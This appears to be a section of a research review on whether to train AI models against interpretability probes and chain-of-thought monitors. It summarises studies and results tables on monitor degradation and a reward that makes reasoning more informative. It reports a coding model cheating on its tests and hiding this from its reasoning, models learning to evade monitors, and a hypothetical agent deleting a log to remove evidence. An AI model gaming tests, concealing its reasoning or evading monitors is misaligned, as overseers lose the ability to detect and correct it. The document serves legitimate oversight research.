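Many people who work on AI safety object to using any of these methods on advanced models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the tools they use to find out how the model produced it, because they rely on those tools to detect misbehavior. When a monitor plays no part in training and flags nothing, that is good evidence that the model is behaving well. Once training has rewarded the model for not being flagged, the developer can't tell from the monitor whether the model improved or the monitor stopped working. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes an older version of this argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

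One reply is that the damage is measurable and has so far been limited. Newly fitted probes in both studies support this for concepts that the researchers had labelled and could test. They provide much less evidence about concepts such as sabotage, because there are few examples for refitting or checking a probe. The experiments also lasted at most a few hundred updates and used models far smaller than the leading ones.

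Another reply is that all alignment training uses imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour, including ratings of final outputs, so internal ones are not uniquely dangerous. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) takes roughly this position. It tentatively favours more openness to such training, while granting that training on any proxy partly rewards misbehaviour the proxy misses. The point about outputs is fair, but developers can still look inside a model if training on its outputs goes wrong, and they have less left to check with if they have trained on its internals too. They can keep some detectors out of training, although detectors for closely related concepts might fail together.

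Byrnes accepts the objection for language models but describes a case where it would not apply. People feel good when they believe that a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward system must somehow read beliefs. On Byrnes's account, the reward then changes what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs it was based on. Goodfire's frozen copy has a similar property, since training never alters the activations used to compute the score. The analogy is limited because a language model has no separate store of desires. The same weights hold what it knows and determine what it writes. Byrnes expects subtler problems even in the brain-like design.

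The objection is weakest against reliance penalties. A penalty on expression rewards the model for a low reading, but the slope penalty on the résumé screener doesn't reward the model for weakening the gender signal. The same kind of penalty left the monitor intact in the bird experiment, which is consistent with the objection if the objection is to what the loss rewards rather than to any use of internals.

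### What ordinary training does to written reasoning

Overseers can also read a model's written reasoning, which requires no probe. Developers mostly follow Mowshowitz's rule when training models that write out their reasoning. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that this monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning, because a model probably has to write such reasoning down. The Forum recommends that, all else equal, developers not train the reasoning to "look nice". Developers can easily break the rule by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors exposed written reasoning to the training signal in Claude Opus 4.6 and other Anthropic models.

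Ordinary reinforcement learning may make a model's reasoning more informative even if developers don't train the reasoning directly. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested when this happens. They trained two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, using rewards only for correct answers and format. They added hints to test questions and had another model judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. They multiplied the share of influenced answers that the judge caught by the share of other answers that it cleared, so 70 and 80 per cent would give a score of 0.56.

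| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures come from the best checkpoint in the period, so chance accounts for some of each gain, and the ranking is more informative than the sizes of the gains. Exercises in following precise instructions helped most, and they also helped when the researchers added them after training on other subjects. Science training made the larger model's reasoning less informative on several tests. Very hard mathematics problems produced an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. Skill at the tasks did not consistently predict the scores, so developers can't count on more capable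 models being more readable.

Xiong and colleagues also found that the scores rose as models attended more to the prompt, and tended to fall as attention from the answer to the reasoning increased. A model could therefore mention a hint because it is attending closely to the question, while its reasoning has little effect on its answer.

### A reward for reasoning that predicts the answer

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) treats written reasoning as another representation that a model learns because it helps produce rewarded answers. Such training does not necessarily preserve the information a monitor needs. To address this, the paper proposes rewarding reasoning for being informative about the output, without naming a concept or consulting a monitor.

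For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ pairs of reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$. The reward compares the probability of an output given its own reasoning with its average probability given all $n$ pieces of reasoning:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right)\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. Averaged over many samples, this estimates the *mutual information* between reasoning and output, meaning how much the reasoning tells a reader about the output beyond what the prompt does.

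If a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after another piece of reasoning, the average is 0.5 and the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.5)\approx0.47$. If both probabilities are 0.8, the reward is zero, because the model is equally likely to give that output after either text.

A model might raise this reward by attaching new private meanings to its words, or by changing its behaviour arbitrarily. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning may drift from those of the original model:

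$$\max_\theta\;R_{\text{MI}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi_\theta(o\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x,z)\big)\le\epsilon .$$

$R_{\text{MI}}$ combines the rewards with a cap on the most informative quarter, so that training concentrates on the rest. $D_{\chi^2}$ measures the distance between distributions, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted drift.

### Better monitors, and what they cost

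The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on three sets of harmful requests. They cut off its reasoning at various points and had monitors predict whether the eventual reply would be safe. One monitor was a language model that read the partial text, and another was a linear probe on the activations at the cut. The table gives their accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe replies, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

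| Requests | Text monitor, before | After | Activation probe, before | After | Unsafe replies, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 80.2% | 25.7% | 19.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 77.1% | 31.1% | 22.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 73.6% | 21.9% | 22.8% |

The probe improved even though the reward didn't use it, so training for one monitor also helped the other. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this, because the reasoning became slightly shorter on all three sets, and a reward for length alone gave no consistent gain. On StrongREJECT, however, both monitors did slightly worse on a measure that combines the share of unsafe replies they catch with the share of their alarms that are correct. Unsafe replies had become rarer there, which tends to lower the share of correct alarms.

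The reward also repaired reasoning that other training had damaged. One coding model had learned to cheat on its tests and leave this out of its reasoning, so a monitor caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating. The new training raised this to 37.4 per cent, with false alarms on 3.9 per cent of honest solutions, and reduced the model's cheating from 86 per cent of cases to 27 per cent. Dropping the limit on drift raised detection to 54.5 per cent, but it also raised false alarms to 20.1 per cent and made correct programs much rarer.

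To measure how much capability the model lost, Anwar and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-OSS-120B, the original and one they had already taught to keep its reasoning short. They tested both on difficult science questions, a broad knowledge test and competition mathematics.

| Accuracy | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| With the readability reward | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
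| Shortened reasoning | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| The same with the readability reward | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

The largest drop in accuracy is 0.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance on 198 questions. The drawback is longer reasoning. On the science questions, the original model's reasoning grew from an average of 71 sentences to 115. Without the limit on drift, the shortened model's accuracy on the same questions fell to 27 per cent, so keeping the drop small depends on that limit.

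Reasoning can be informative without determining the answer. Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that shifted the probability of the final answer by at least 10 percentage points. In the shortened model, the share of reasoning texts with such a passage rose from 37 to 42 per cent, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The experiments also cover only single replies. Training agents that act over many steps would need far more sampling, because the reward compares each output with several alternative lines of reasoning.

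The reward is also the same for different reasons that lead to the same action. If an agent is about to delete a log, "clear out the old files, starting with this log" predicts the command as well as "remove the evidence" does. An overseer cares which reason is true, but stating the true one earns no extra reward.
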